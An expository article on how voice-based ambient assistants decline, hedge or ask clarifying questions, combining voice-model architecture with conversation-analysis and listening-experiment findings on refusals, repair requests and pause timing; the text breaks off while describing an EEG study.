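# Refusals and clarifying questions in spoken ambient assistants

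## Spoken ambient assistants and the three ways they hold back

An ambient assistant is an AI assistant that people use mainly by voice and that stays available in a room or on the body. A kitchen smart speaker is a familiar example, but ambient assistants also run in phone voice modes, earbuds, pendants, and glasses with a camera and small speakers. People ask them for timers, songs and the weather, but also for help with things where a mistake does harm, such as checking a medication dose, making a payment, or sending a message, which could go to the wrong person. Sometimes the assistant should decline, answer while making clear that the answer may be wrong, or ask a question first. Text chatbots face the same choice, but a spoken reply takes time to listen to, other people in the room can hear it, and the user may miss some of the words.

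OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that count includes dictation, where the software only transcribes what they say.

The devices differ in when they start to process speech. Most smart speakers and many glasses wait for a wake word, a fixed phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A small program on the device checks incoming sound for that phrase, and the rest of the system stays idle until the program finds a match. A phone's voice mode usually starts with a tap and keeps the microphone open until the user ends the session. Some pendants listen all day without a wake word. A wake word is decent evidence that somebody is addressing the assistant, though false matches happen. Without one, a device that is always listening has to work out whether a remark was meant for it or for another person before deciding how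 to respond.

*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's first device would be a movable speaker with no screen, planned for release in 2027. The device might use cameras, sensors and personal data to act more proactively. Without a screen, it would have to speak any refusal, caveat or list of options aloud.

### One question through a chained system

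Suppose a person wearing camera glasses looks at a pill bottle and says, "Can I take two more of these?"

In a chained, or cascaded, system, several programs handle the question one after another. The first step is end-of-turn detection, which means deciding that the user has finished speaking. The simplest method is a silence timer, which ends the turn once the microphone has picked up no speech for, say, 0.7 seconds. No single setting suits everyone. If the wearer says "Can I take two more", stops to turn the bottle round, and then adds "of these", a short timer ends the turn at the pause and the system starts answering half a question. A longer timer avoids this but adds extra wait to every reply.

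Next, a speech-to-text model transcribes the recording. A language model takes the transcript, along with a camera image if the product supports one, and generates a reply, which a text-to-speech model converts to audio. Eden AI, a company that sells access to such components, estimates a total delay of about 900 milliseconds for a five-second request and a three-sentence reply: 300 to finish the transcript, 200 for the language model to produce its first piece of text and 400 for the first audio. This is a vendor's rough estimate for one choice of components, and it may not include any silence that the timer waits through.

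The chain also loses information, because a transcript keeps the wearer's words but drops most of how the wearer said them. A worried "two more?" and an idle one can reach the language model as the same text. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) makes the general complaint that each handoff adds delay and another chance to lose timing and context. OpenAI was selling a replacement for the chain, but its criticism follows from how the chain is designed.

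An intermediate design uses a single model to listen and speak, but still works in turns. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which used this design, cut the delay but kept the silence timer. OpenAI now concedes that a brief pause or background noise could register as the end of a turn, causing the model to interrupt.

### The same question through a full-duplex model

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026, works this way. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. When the wearer stops to turn the bottle round, the model doesn't have to wait for a timer to run out before it responds. It can stay quiet or produce a backchannel, a short sound such as "mm-hm" that shows listening without taking the turn. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, therefore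 leaves turn detection to the model when it runs GPT-Live, and simply streams audio in and plays audio out.

GPT-Live-1 itself now guesses when a speaker has finished, and it can still mistake a thinking pause for the end of a turn. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), a newsletter article on the release, therefore goes too far when it argues that the design makes such guessing redundant. According to OpenAI, the language-tutoring company Speak found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 interrupted its learners almost 80 percent less than earlier turn-based systems did. That figure comes from a customer and appears in a launch announcement, and even if it is accurate, around a fifth of the interruptions remain. Backchannels add another hazard, because a friendly "mm-hm" after "Can I take two more of these?" sounds a lot like yes.

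GPT-Live-1 passes harder questions to another model. At launch that was GPT-5.5, a text model, and developers can now use GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the voice model decides when a question needs help and sends it, with the conversation so far, to the backend (the text model and any search or other tools it has). The backend returns a result, which the voice model speaks. The conversation can continue while the backend works, so the wearer might add "I had two at lunch" before it has found the dose.

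With this division of labour, the wearer may not hear a warning that the backend wrote. A developer's application can send back a finished answer as text for the voice model to speak, and OpenAI trained the voice model to paraphrase such text. If the backend writes "two more, but only if six hours have passed since the last dose", a paraphrase could drop the condition and still sound like a fair summary. This risk is inferred from the design, and the guide gives no measurements of it. The guide does warn that a completed backend response "does not itself mean the user heard the answer". If the wearer talks over the reply, the backend's record can show a warning that the wearer never heard. Interrupting the speech also doesn't stop the backend's work. If the wearer says "no, wait" while the assistant is reordering the pills, the voice may stop but the order may still go through, unless the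 developer has written code to cancel it.

OpenAI has already replaced this first version for some users. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1.1 reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on October 15, 2026 and outside developers in November. OpenAI says the new version recognises letters and digits more reliably, which matters when the digits give the strength of a medicine tablet.

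GPT-Live would not have helped the glasses wearer at launch, because its version in ChatGPT accepted uploaded images but not live video. Google's competing Gemini 3.5 Live, from August 2026, does process live video and handles mid-sentence interruptions better than Google's previous model, according to TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things*. OpenAI's design combined full-duplex speech with a background reasoning model, and both ideas had been used before. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces full-duplex speech back to Moshi, a 2024 model from the French laboratory Kyutai that Nvidia used as the basis for PersonaPlex. Thinking Machines Lab's TML-Interaction-Small had already paired a conversational model with a reasoning model in the background.

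### Refusing, hedging and asking

Suppose the camera has caught only the part of the label that identifies the drug as acetaminophen, a common painkiller that can damage the liver in overdose. The strength is on the side facing away from the lens. "Two more" suggests that the wearer has already taken some, but not how many or when. The assistant has to answer a yes-or-no question without these facts.

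The assistant can refuse by saying, "I can't judge that safely. A pharmacist can, and the label gives the daily limit." A refusal is a response that does not do what the user asked, whether or not the assistant says so. Explaining what acetaminophen is for would also be a refusal, and a worse one, because the wearer might listen to most of the explanation before noticing that it didn't answer the question.

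The assistant can hedge, which means using wording or tone to mark an answer as uncertain. For example, it might say, "Probably, if your last dose was over six hours ago, but I can't read the whole label." The wearer can act on this answer, but has to check when they took their last dose.

The assistant can also ask, "When did you last take some?" This is a clarifying question, which settles what the user said or meant before the assistant acts. A confirmation instead reads back a request the assistant believes it has understood and asks for a yes before going ahead ("Order another bottle of these, yes?"). Confirmations guard against mishearing and acting too soon. One would do little for the wearer here, because the assistant heard the question correctly but lacks the facts needed to answer it.

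An assistant can also combine these replies. It might ask about the last dose, give a hedged answer, and refuse if the wearer turns out to have taken ten tablets since breakfast. The best reply depends on what the assistant can see, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much the reply itself burdens the wearer, which is more in speech than it looks on paper.

### What the words cost when someone has to hear them

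Chatbot users will recognise this sort of refusal: "I'm not able to give medical advice, and I can't tell you whether it's safe to take more of any medication. Everyone's situation is different, and taking too much can be harmful. Please read the label carefully and speak to your doctor or pharmacist before taking another dose. If you think you may have taken too much, contact emergency services." It is 60 words long and takes 24 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, a usual round figure for unhurried English speech.

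Someone reading this response on a phone can skim the boilerplate, find the word "pharmacist" and move on, but a listener has to hear the 24 seconds of speech in order. The first thing the wearer can act on, "Please read the label", begins after 32 words, or nearly 13 seconds. The line about emergency services, which matters most to anyone who has taken too many, begins after 19 seconds.

The assistant holds the floor all this time, meaning it has the turn to talk, and the wearer can wait or talk over it. A full-duplex model makes talking over it easier, but a wearer who does so at the ten-second mark won't hear the emergency line. The 15-word refusal given earlier takes six seconds and gets to the pharmacist in two, but it has no emergency line. Some of OpenAI's examples for developers lean towards short replies. One piece of sample code requests "two short spoken sentences" from the backend,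 and a sample instruction for use after a blocked request has the model explain briefly that it cannot help and then wait for the user. Developers are free to ignore these templates.

A clarifying question seems quick by comparison. "When did you last take some?" is six words, or 2.4 seconds, and the wearer's answer, "About noon, two of them", takes another two seconds. If the system then needs Eden AI's 900 milliseconds to start its next reply, the question delays the real answer by 5.3 seconds, plus the time the wearer spends remembering. That delay is well worth it if the wearer's answer changes what the assistant says next. Three such questions in a row take about 16 seconds, in which time the wearer could have read the bottle.

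Bystanders can also overhear a spoken exchange that would go unnoticed on a screen. Everyone in earshot can hear a speaker on a shelf, and the open speakers in a pair of glasses can leak sound in a quiet place. If the assistant names the drug when it refuses, bystanders learn which drug the user asked about. A clarifying question can be worse, because the user has to answer it aloud. Earbuds hide the assistant's half of the exchange, but a wearer on a crowded train still has to say how many painkillers they took and when.

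The user may also mishear the reply. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse. "Can't" is easily heard as "can", because the final t that marks the refusal is faint in ordinary speech. If a running tap drowns out the second half of the hedge about acetaminophen, the wearer hears only "Probably". A reader can reread text, but a listener has to ask for a repeat, and won't do so if they are confident in what they misheard. A clarifying question adds a second risk, because the system also has to recognise the user's answer, and OpenAI's own guide warns that transcripts may contain mistakes.

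### Too much caution and too little

An assistant can make the mistake of holding back when it should answer. Refusing a safe request is over-refusal, and a needless hedge or question is a milder form of the same mistake. If the bottle on the counter holds vitamin C, the 24-second refusal is almost entirely a waste of the wearer's time. The opposite mistake is to go ahead when the assistant should hold back, such as by saying "Sure, go ahead" to someone who has already taken a full day's worth of acetaminophen. One error of that kind can outweigh many needless refusals. Most requests to a kitchen speaker are far less risky. If the assistant starts the wrong song, for example, the user can stop it.

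Calibrated caution means declining, hedging or asking only as often, and at such length, as the likelihood and seriousness of a mistake justify. With the same information, an assistant that refuses more readily will make fewer dangerous mistakes and more annoying ones. A good clarifying question can reduce both by giving the assistant a fact it lacked, but answering takes the user a few seconds and sometimes means revealing something private.

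Too much caution is harder to notice than too little. Developers look for unsafe answers. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for instance, rate how safely the models respond to difficult prompts about subjects such as self-harm and violence, so they mainly reflect too little caution. Excessive caution leaves less evidence. The wearer of the glasses is told at length to consult a doctor, takes the pills or doesn't, and perhaps doesn't ask next time.

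## How people decline and ask for clarification in recorded conversation

People turn each other down and ask each other what they meant many times a day, and researchers have been recording these exchanges for about half a century. Most of this work is in conversation analysis, which uses detailed transcripts of recorded interaction to study how talk is organised. The transcripts include details that speech-to-text models usually leave out, such as breaths, stretched vowels, words broken off halfway, and silences timed to a tenth of a second. The people in the recordings below were talking to each other rather than to an assistant, but like an assistant they had to work out how to say no, how to say "yes, but", and what to do when they hadn't quite caught the question.

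### Paired turns and preference

Many turns in conversation come in pairs, which conversation analysts call adjacency pairs. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and an invitation for a yes or a no. Once one person has invited another for coffee, whatever the other person does next counts as a response, even if they do nothing.

An invitation is built to receive a yes, so analysts call accepting it the preferred response. Declining is a dispreferred response, one that goes against what the previous turn was built to receive. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) use "preference" for the way turns and sequences are organised, and explicitly not for the speakers' motives. For example, a no is still dispreferred when someone invites a cousin to dinner out of duty and hopes the cousin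 will decline.

A request works the same way, so an assistant that refuses one gives a dispreferred response, however good its reasons. The wording of a yes-or-no question determines which answer is preferred. The preferred answer to "Can I take two more of these?" is yes, while the preferred answer to "I shouldn't take any more of these, should I?" is no. If the safe answer is no, the assistant has to give a dispreferred answer to the first question but can simply agree with the second.

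### Rose invites Bea twice

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reprints two invitations from a single phone call. Writers on preference have compared the two since 1979. In one, Rose asks, "Why don't you come and see me sometimes," and Bea says "I would like to," with no "well" or explanation, before Rose has finished the last word.

In the other, Rose invites Bea over for coffee that morning. Bea says "uh-huh", takes a breath, says "Well" and tells Rose "that's awfully sweet of you" before declining with "I don't think I can make it this morning." After another breath, an "um" and 0.3 seconds of silence, she adds that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

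The start of a response often signals that a plain yes isn't coming. In the phone calls that Kendrick and Torreira collected, "well" opened 29 percent of refusals but only 5 percent of acceptances, and a response that began with it had a 78 percent chance of being a refusal. "Um" (67 percent) and an audible in-breath (60 percent) were weaker signs. When a response had none of the three, the chance of refusal was 21 percent.

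Bea then expresses appreciation, which treats the invitation as welcome although she is about to turn it down. She mitigates the refusal by saying "I don't think I can", which is softer than "I can't", and "this morning" limits it to one occasion. She refuses only after thanking the caller, and she never says "no". She finishes by explaining why she is unable to come, without suggesting that she would rather not.

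Bea's turn seems much better than the 60-word chatbot refusal in the previous section, though both have softeners and reasons. She uses about 30 words and has declined by the fifteenth. More importantly, her reason is specific to that morning and that phone. The chatbot's "Everyone's situation is different" would fit any question about any drug, so a listener can't learn from it why the assistant won't answer this one. "I can't see the strength on the label" would be closer to what Bea does.

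### Declining plainly and accepting hesitantly

People can also decline quickly and plainly or accept with hesitation, unlike Bea in her two replies. When a caller named Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to a carnival, she says "Oh no" about a tenth of a second later, and only then explains that she's too tired. When Skip proposes Sunday for a visit, Joyce waits over half a second and says "Yes, as far as I know", because she still has to check with her husband.

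A plain no can be friendlier than a hesitant one. When Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as a small repayment for a favour, Joy cuts in with "for goodness sake no I don't want anything". If she had hesitated, she might have seemed to be considering payment for a kindness.

Kendrick and Torreira sorted 195 responses into four types. They measured the gap before each response, the silence from the end of the previous speaker's turn to the first word or particle of the response.

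| Response | Number | Commonest gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | "What a good idea" |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | "Yes, as far as I know" |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 325 ms | "No, I don't think so" |
| Flat refusal | 18 | 50 ms before the other speaker finished | "Oh no" |

The flat refusals are the fastest, and the qualified acceptances are the slowest. An assistant's hedge ("Probably, if your last dose was over six hours ago") resembles Joyce's answer because it grants the request but attaches a condition. In human conversation, acceptances of this kind have a lot in common with refusals.

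### Whether refusals come late

The older view was that refusals generally follow a longer gap. Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of conversation analysis, wrote in 2007 that the gap before a dispreferred response, such as a refusal, is "commonly overlong". In an often-reprinted example that fits this view, one speaker asks, "Do they have a good cook there?" and gets 1.7 seconds of silence. The first speaker then asks, "Nothing special?", and the other person says no, everybody takes turns. The questioner seems to have taken the silence to mean the answer would be no, and reworded the question so that a no would count as agreeing.

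Timing data also supported the view that refusals come more slowly than acceptances. Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed the answers to 219 yes-or-no questions and found an average gap of about 75 milliseconds before a yes and 400 before a no. But a few very long silences can raise an average considerably, even if most refusals come as fast as most acceptances.

Kendrick and Torreira examined the full distribution of gaps before 195 responses to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals. They found these responses by searching 185 phone calls. The other person accepted in 123 cases and didn't in 72. The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both groups. When the researchers measured to the first audible sound instead, refusals most often began about 50 milliseconds earlier than acceptances, because people often breathe in before refusing and can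 do so while the other person is still talking.

Refusals do come late, but most of the delay falls within the refusing turn, after the speaker has started making sounds. Bea makes a sound 151 milliseconds after Rose's invitation, which is fast, but her first word after the opening noises and "well" comes at 767 milliseconds. Across the collection, the most common time to reach that point was about 600 milliseconds for refusals and 300 for acceptances.

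A quarter of refusals began after more than 700 milliseconds, compared with 9 percent of acceptances. Those percentages work out at 18 refusals and 11 acceptances, so the article overstates the pattern when it describes very late responses as refusals "with very few exceptions". Nine of the 11 late acceptances were qualified. A long silence was a much better sign of a hesitant reply, whether acceptance or refusal (26 of the 29), than of a refusal (18 of the 29). Most refusals (54 of the 72) began sooner.

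Shorter delays also gave some information, but only about the format of the response, so a half-second gap suggests a qualified yes more than a no. Among responses that began 150 to 300 milliseconds after the other speaker finished, 76 percent were plain in format. The share dropped to 42 percent just past 300 milliseconds and to 15 percent after 600.

One choice in the method favours the newer view. The researchers excluded 33 sequences in which they couldn't measure a clean gap, either because the first speaker had added something after a silence or because the other person had asked a question before responding. The exchange about the cook is of this kind. If a silence that would lead to a refusal often prompts the first speaker to speak again, the 195 cases understate how often trouble begins with silence. The finding that ordinary refusals start promptly still holds, but the figure of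 18 late ones is probably low.

### Refusals without the word "no"

Kendrick and Torreira counted a response as a refusal if no part of it accepted. They couldn't look for "no", because refusals often lack it. In the following two exchanges, the reply contains neither a yes nor a no. When Emma invites Nancy to come down and see her, Nancy replies, "You're a real sweetheart," and seven tenths of a second later wishes Emma had a car, so that Emma could come to her. When Mark proposes that Joanne call him on Saturday, Joanne says she'll probably call on Thursday.

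Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just say no?*, applied this finding to sexual refusals, where a missed refusal does serious harm. Public campaigns had urged young women to refuse unwanted sex by simply saying no. Kitzinger and Frith showed that young women could describe in some detail how people ordinarily refuse, and argued that the slogan may be counterproductive. If people normally refuse with a pause, a softener and a reason, then advice to use a bare "no" asks women to talk in a way that hardly anyone does, and implies that the usual way doesn't count. The study's evidence came from the people who refuse, so it can't show by itself how the other party understands them.

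When an assistant asks for confirmation, the user may decline without saying "no." Suppose it asks, "Order another bottle of these, yes?" and the user answers, "Well, I've still got half of this one." By ordinary standards the user has declined, but software that goes ahead unless it detects "no" or "cancel" will place the order.

### Looking away and texting late

Rose could only hear the other person on the phone, but people talking face to face can also watch each other's eyes. For *Gaze Direction Signals Response Preference in Conversation*, Kendrick and Holler (2017) put eye-tracking glasses on seven groups of three friends or acquaintances and let each group talk for about 20 minutes. They studied 184 answers to yes-or-no questions. They classed an answer as dispreferred if it went against the wording of the question, such as "no, Australia" in reply to "all your family's in England,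 I expect". Most of the questions were requests for information or confirmation, so few of these answers were refusals in the everyday sense.

People looked away from the questioner in 82 percent of dispreferred answers and 40 percent of preferred ones. But preferred answers were twice as common overall, so only 50 of the 99 answers given with averted eyes were dispreferred. Steady gaze was more informative, since 74 of the 85 answers given with it were preferred. People also look away when they are thinking or about to give a long answer.

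Questioners sometimes responded to an averted gaze before any answer came. Ann asks Catherine whether she felt at home in the conservative Dutch region where she used to live. As the question nears its end, Catherine rubs her lip and looks away. Ann drags out the word "people" for more than a second, then asks the easier question of whether Catherine could find a way of feeling at home there. Catherine answers, "Not really." The whole collection contains only six such cases, and in each the other person had also given some further sign, such as a breath or a delay. A smart speaker cannot look away, so it can warn of a disappointing answer only through its words, voice and timing.

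Delay seems to matter in text messages too. *Dispreferred responses when texting* (Rendle-Short, 2015) examined 329 text-message exchanges and found that a reply to a request or invitation that took more than a minute was much more likely to be a no than a yes. Breathing and speech planning can't explain a minute's delay. Texters may have been putting off an awkward message, although some were presumably checking their calendars and said no because they were busy.

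### Fixing trouble in hearing and understanding

Repair is how speakers fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff and colleagues chose this word over "correction" because there may be no mistake to correct, as when someone stops to search for a name or says "huh?" to a clear sentence.

Speakers fix most conversational problems themselves, usually before their turn ends. Listeners generally let them finish and often wait slightly longer, which gives them another chance to correct themselves. In one recording, a speaker says that a store has terra cotta floors, pauses, and then adds, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." A listener who replied during the pause would have been talking about the wrong kind of floor. Assistants with a short silence timer routinely reply during such pauses.

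If a speaker doesn't fix a problem with what they just said, the listener can make a repair request, a turn that signals the problem and leaves the speaker to fix it. Schegloff and colleagues found that listeners did this even when they plainly knew the correction. In one example, Ken says that somebody likes "that waiter over there". Al could correct him by saying "waitress" but instead asks, "Wait-er?", and Ken corrects himself.

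An assistant's clarifying question is a repair request when it concerns something the wearer said, as in "Two more of what?" The assistant may also ask for a fact the wearer never mentioned, as in "When did you last take some?" The research on repair applies directly to the first kind of question and only loosely to the second.

### From "huh?" to "you mean Tuesday?"

Schegloff and colleagues rank the formats for repair requests by strength, meaning how precisely each one locates the trouble. "Huh?" and "what?" are the weakest, since they show only that something went wrong. Question words come next. When one speaker reports that Sibbie's sister had a baby boy, the other asks "Who?", which shows that they caught the news but missed the person. A question word with part of the sentence repeated around it is stronger still, as in "All the what?" after a complaint about trucks ("semis") going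 by at night.

A listener can also repeat part of what the speaker said. One student says that on certain days she is home by ten past one. Her friend asks, "One ten?" and the student corrects the time to two o'clock, because her class ends at ten past one. The friend had heard correctly, but the question led the student to correct her mistake. This is the best argument for having an assistant confirm what it heard, even when it heard correctly.

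The strongest format for a clarification request is a candidate understanding, where the listener offers an interpretation for the speaker to accept or reject ("You mean Tuesday?"). In one recording, a visitor says they are staying until Monday, and the other person starts with "Till", breaks off, and says, "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow". Schegloff and colleagues cite this as evidence that people prefer stronger formats, because they interrupt a weaker request to replace it with a stronger one and not the reverse. When one request fails, the next is usually more precise. In another recording, a listener who can't work out where somebody's cousin teaches asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The last guess is wrong, but it gets the other speaker to explain that it's a big university.

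In the pill bottle example, a specific request saves the wearer time and effort. If the assistant says "Huh?", the wearer has to repeat all seven words of "Can I take two more of these?", and the two turns take 3.2 seconds at 150 words a minute. If it asks "You mean the acetaminophen?", the wearer only has to say "yes", and the two turns take 2 seconds. The specific question also tells the wearer what the assistant caught. After "Huh?", they can't tell whether to speak up, slow down or turn the bottle round.

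The examples so far are all in English. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared informal conversation in 12 languages from five continents, including Lao, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 repair requests in 48.5 hours of conversation, or one about every 1.4 minutes. Three formats made up 92 percent of cases on average, and every language had all three: an open request ("huh?"), a request about one part ("who?"), and an interpretation offered for the other person to confirm ("she had a boy?").

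In all 12 languages, people tended to ask for clarification in the most specific way they could. This is slightly surprising, because "huh?" takes the asker the least work. In writing, open requests such as "huh?" averaged under four characters, while offered interpretations averaged 13. Whoever asks the more specific question does work that the other person would otherwise have to do, which keeps the whole exchange short. On average, the request and the clarification together were about as long as the single turn that caused the trouble.

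People were more likely to ask for clarification with an open request such as "huh?" when they had little information about what had been said. The estimated chance of their choosing an open request was 39 percent in ordinary conditions, 78 percent if there had been noise during the unclear turn, and 76 percent if the listener had been busy with something else. It was only 9 percent if the unclear turn answered a question, presumably because the listener already knew roughly what to expect. "Sorry, what was that?" is therefore a good response from a kitchen speaker when a tap is running, but a poor one if the device missed only the name of the song.

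The mix of repair requests also depends on what people are doing. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 19 Dutch pairs in which one person described odd geometric objects and the other had to pick them out on a screen. Of the 293 repair requests, 252 offered an interpretation and only 10 were open. The partners had a small set of objects in front of them, so a listener could usually make a decent guess. An assistant choosing between two contacts called Anna is in a similar position, and can ask "Anna Lee?" without first asking "who?".

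### The pause before a repair request

Repair requests come late. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, measured the gap before 169 repair requests in video recordings of English-speaking friends and families chatting, cooking, eating or playing games. The most common gap was about 700 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for answers to yes-or-no questions in the same recordings.

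More specific requests for clarification tended to come sooner. "Huh?" and similar requests most often followed a gap of 700 to 800 milliseconds, while requests that specified the problem most often came after about 400. The medians were closer (787 and 633 milliseconds), and the timings overlapped considerably.

Kendrick also looked at what people did during the silence. Some were still working out what they had heard. Alex asks Rob whether he bought some lemonade, and after nearly a second Rob says, "Buy some what," and then supplies "lemonade" himself before Alex can repeat it. Other silences gave the speaker a chance to be clearer. During a game of Monopoly, Rick tells Luke that he has "the thing" Rick needs. Luke looks through his cards without speaking. Rick points and adds "Over there", then "The reds", and Luke never has to ask. In other cases, the listener raised their eyebrows or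 made a puzzled face, which could be enough to prompt an explanation.

Waiting therefore sometimes makes the question unnecessary. A voice assistant could also wait, but its user would have less information than Rick, who could see Luke searching. A user who hears nothing from a speaker for 700 milliseconds can't tell whether it has not understood the request, is still processing it or is switched off.

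Outright corrections were different. When Ben mentions the "Butterworth diet", James says "Butterfield" before Ben has finished the phrase. Schegloff and colleagues had described correcting another person as dispreferred, and a dispreferred turn would be expected to come late or be softened. But the 12 corrections that Kendrick could time mostly came after only 200 to 300 milliseconds. The sample is small, and nearly all the corrections in the recordings concerned names, numbers or mangled words, but they suggest that people can correct a wrong name without much delay or softening.

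### When a question sounds like an objection

Schegloff and colleagues note that people also regularly use repair requests, and hear them, as "pre-disagreements". This matters a great deal for an assistant that asks before it acts. In one of their recordings, a speaker says that it's about three o'clock, so a friend is probably free, and suggests calling her. The other person asks, "What time is it?" The first speaker, already less sure, replies, "Three, isn't it?" The other says they thought it was earlier, and the first gives way, saying, "Oh, two. Sorry."

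Schegloff, in *On dispensability*, reports that people who receive a repair request often back down or sound less certain, as though they expected disagreement. Repeating themselves would be enough if the other person hadn't heard, but they often suspect another problem.

A repair request can also come before a refusal. In one of the phone calls that Kendrick and Torreira left out of their count, the caller proposes "tomorrow night". After more than a second, broken only by a click of the caller's tongue, the other person, who has heard the day well enough to repeat it, asks, "Tomorrow night?" The caller adds that this means Saturday, and the other person answers, "I don't know about that".

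Suppose the wearer of the glasses is looking at a bottle of acetaminophen and says, "Order another bottle of these." After a pause of 0.9 seconds, the assistant replies, "Another bottle?" It may only be checking that it heard correctly, but from a person, the same words after the same pause could easily mean "Haven't you had enough?" The wearer might say "well, maybe not" and go without a medicine they need, or might start justifying the purchase. Either way, the assistant still doesn't know whether it heard the order correctly. A fuller question, such as "Did you say another bottle of acetaminophen?", may make it clearer that the assistant is checking what it heard. This is a guess based on how people talk, since these recordings offer no comparison of the two wordings.

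### Where the evidence from people runs out

The findings about timing are the least transferable to assistants. In a chained system, the delay before a reply depends mainly on how long the software takes. At Eden AI's estimate of 900 milliseconds, every reply, even a simple yes, would fall in the range where people on the phone were nearly always hesitating or refusing. Users might learn to ignore the delay, as callers do on a bad satellite link, or they might keep hearing reluctance where there is none. Recordings of human conversation can't be used to tell which will happen, because the silence and the reluctance usually come from the same person. To separate them, researchers have to change the length of the silence and keep the words the same, as in listening experiments.

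The same difficulty affects the wording of a refusal. Bea gave Rose a "well", some thanks, a softener and a reason, all in one turn, and nobody can rerun the call without the thanks to see whether Rose minds. Conversation analysts generally explain such padding as protecting the relationship. Rose and Bea expect to talk again, and Rose has offered something kind. A person asking a smart speaker about a dose has offered nothing that calls for thanks. The reason would still be useful, since the person would learn what is missing and where they might find it. The "well" might also be useful, as a brief warning that the answer is not a simple yes. Experiments on wording could show how many of these parts listeners want from a machine, and tests of language models could show how the models phrase their refusals.

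A habit that is common among friends also isn't necessarily the best policy for a device. People in the 12 languages asked for repair every minute or two, but they were chatting, and leaving a question unasked usually did little harm. They also let a good deal pass that they hadn't fully understood, which an assistant shouldn't do when it is about to send money.

Repair between people works in both directions. Bea can say "huh?" to Rose as easily as Rose can say it to Bea, so both can speak briefly and carelessly. According to Ngo and colleagues, conversational agents can ask users to repeat themselves but mostly have trouble recognising when a user is asking them to do the same. The researchers trained a program to pick out repair requests in the Dutch recordings. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored 79 out of 100 using only a language model's analysis of the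 words, and 95 when they added the sound of the voice and hand-picked features of wording and intonation. They had made repair requests far more common in the test material than they are in real talk, so a working assistant would probably do worse. If a user says "mm, what?" to a six-second refusal and the assistant takes it for a new request, the user loses the one part of the answer that mattered, and a longer refusal would have been better.

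## What listeners infer from pauses, hesitation and tone

Listening experiments can test the effect of a silence separately from the reluctance that usually comes with it. Researchers take a recorded request and answer, change only the length of the silence between them, and ask listeners how they interpret the answer.

### The same "sure" after a longer silence

In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) tested how listeners interpret silence before a reply, using simulated phone calls between friends. In one call, reprinted in *Silence Also Speaks* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the caller mentions that some flyers are ready at the copy shop and asks, "Can you give me a ride over there?" The friend says "Sure" after no gap, 600 milliseconds or 1,200 milliseconds. With each longer gap, listeners rated the person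 answering as less willing to help. When the caller gave an opinion instead of making a request, a longer silence made the other person's agreement seem weaker.

Roberts and colleagues also varied the sound of the "sure" or "yeah". Its length affected the ratings more than its pitch did, mainly when the silence was under a second and listeners could interpret it either way. If listeners treat an assistant as they treated the friend, brightening a slow assistant's intonation should do less to make it sound willing than adjusting the length of the word.

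The ratings fall unevenly as the silence grows. Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017) tested 28 German listeners in *How Long is Too Long?* and found that perceived willingness dropped mostly after the pause passed 600 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues tested Mandarin speakers with six gaps between 200 and 950 milliseconds and found only one clear drop, of about a third of a standard deviation, between 650 and 800. Both results are close to the point in recorded phone calls, about 700 milliseconds, after which refusals outnumber acceptances. Eden AI's estimate for a chained assistant, 900 milliseconds, is longer than all of these.

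The effect of a pause is fairly modest, though. Neo, Witkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Sensitivity to Conversational Inter‐Speaker Gaps in the Broad Autism Phenotype*, played 63 students the same "sure" after a gap of 200 or 700 milliseconds. On six-point scales for qualities such as interest and willingness, the average rating fell from 3.69 after the short gap to 3.25 after the long one. The late "sure" sounded less eager, but still some way from a refusal.

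Most of these experiments used only positive answers. Yu and colleagues also tested "buhao", a plain no, and listeners judged the refusal less firmly meant after a pause of 800 milliseconds than after one of 650. The drop was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. If the effect holds for machines, users may hear a slow refusal as one they could reverse by asking again.

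They then tested "zaishuo", roughly "let's talk about it later". Listeners split almost evenly between taking it as acceptance and taking it as refusal, even though linguists often describe it as a polite Chinese refusal. A gap of 800 milliseconds or more made them only slightly more likely to hear a refusal. An assistant that avoids a request with "Let's come back to that" could leave many users expecting it to comply.

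### What makes a "no" unexpected

Listeners give ratings after the conversation has finished, when they have had time to think. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, studied how listeners respond as the answer arrives. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltage changes on the scalp from one millisecond to the next.

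The researchers cut 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from recorded Dutch phone calls. One was "Do you have a moment next week to receive us?" After each, they added either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds of the original background noise, then a "ja" (yes) or "nee" (no) from elsewhere in the same collection. Thirty-two Dutch speakers heard all 120, with the four combinations of pause and answer mixed together.

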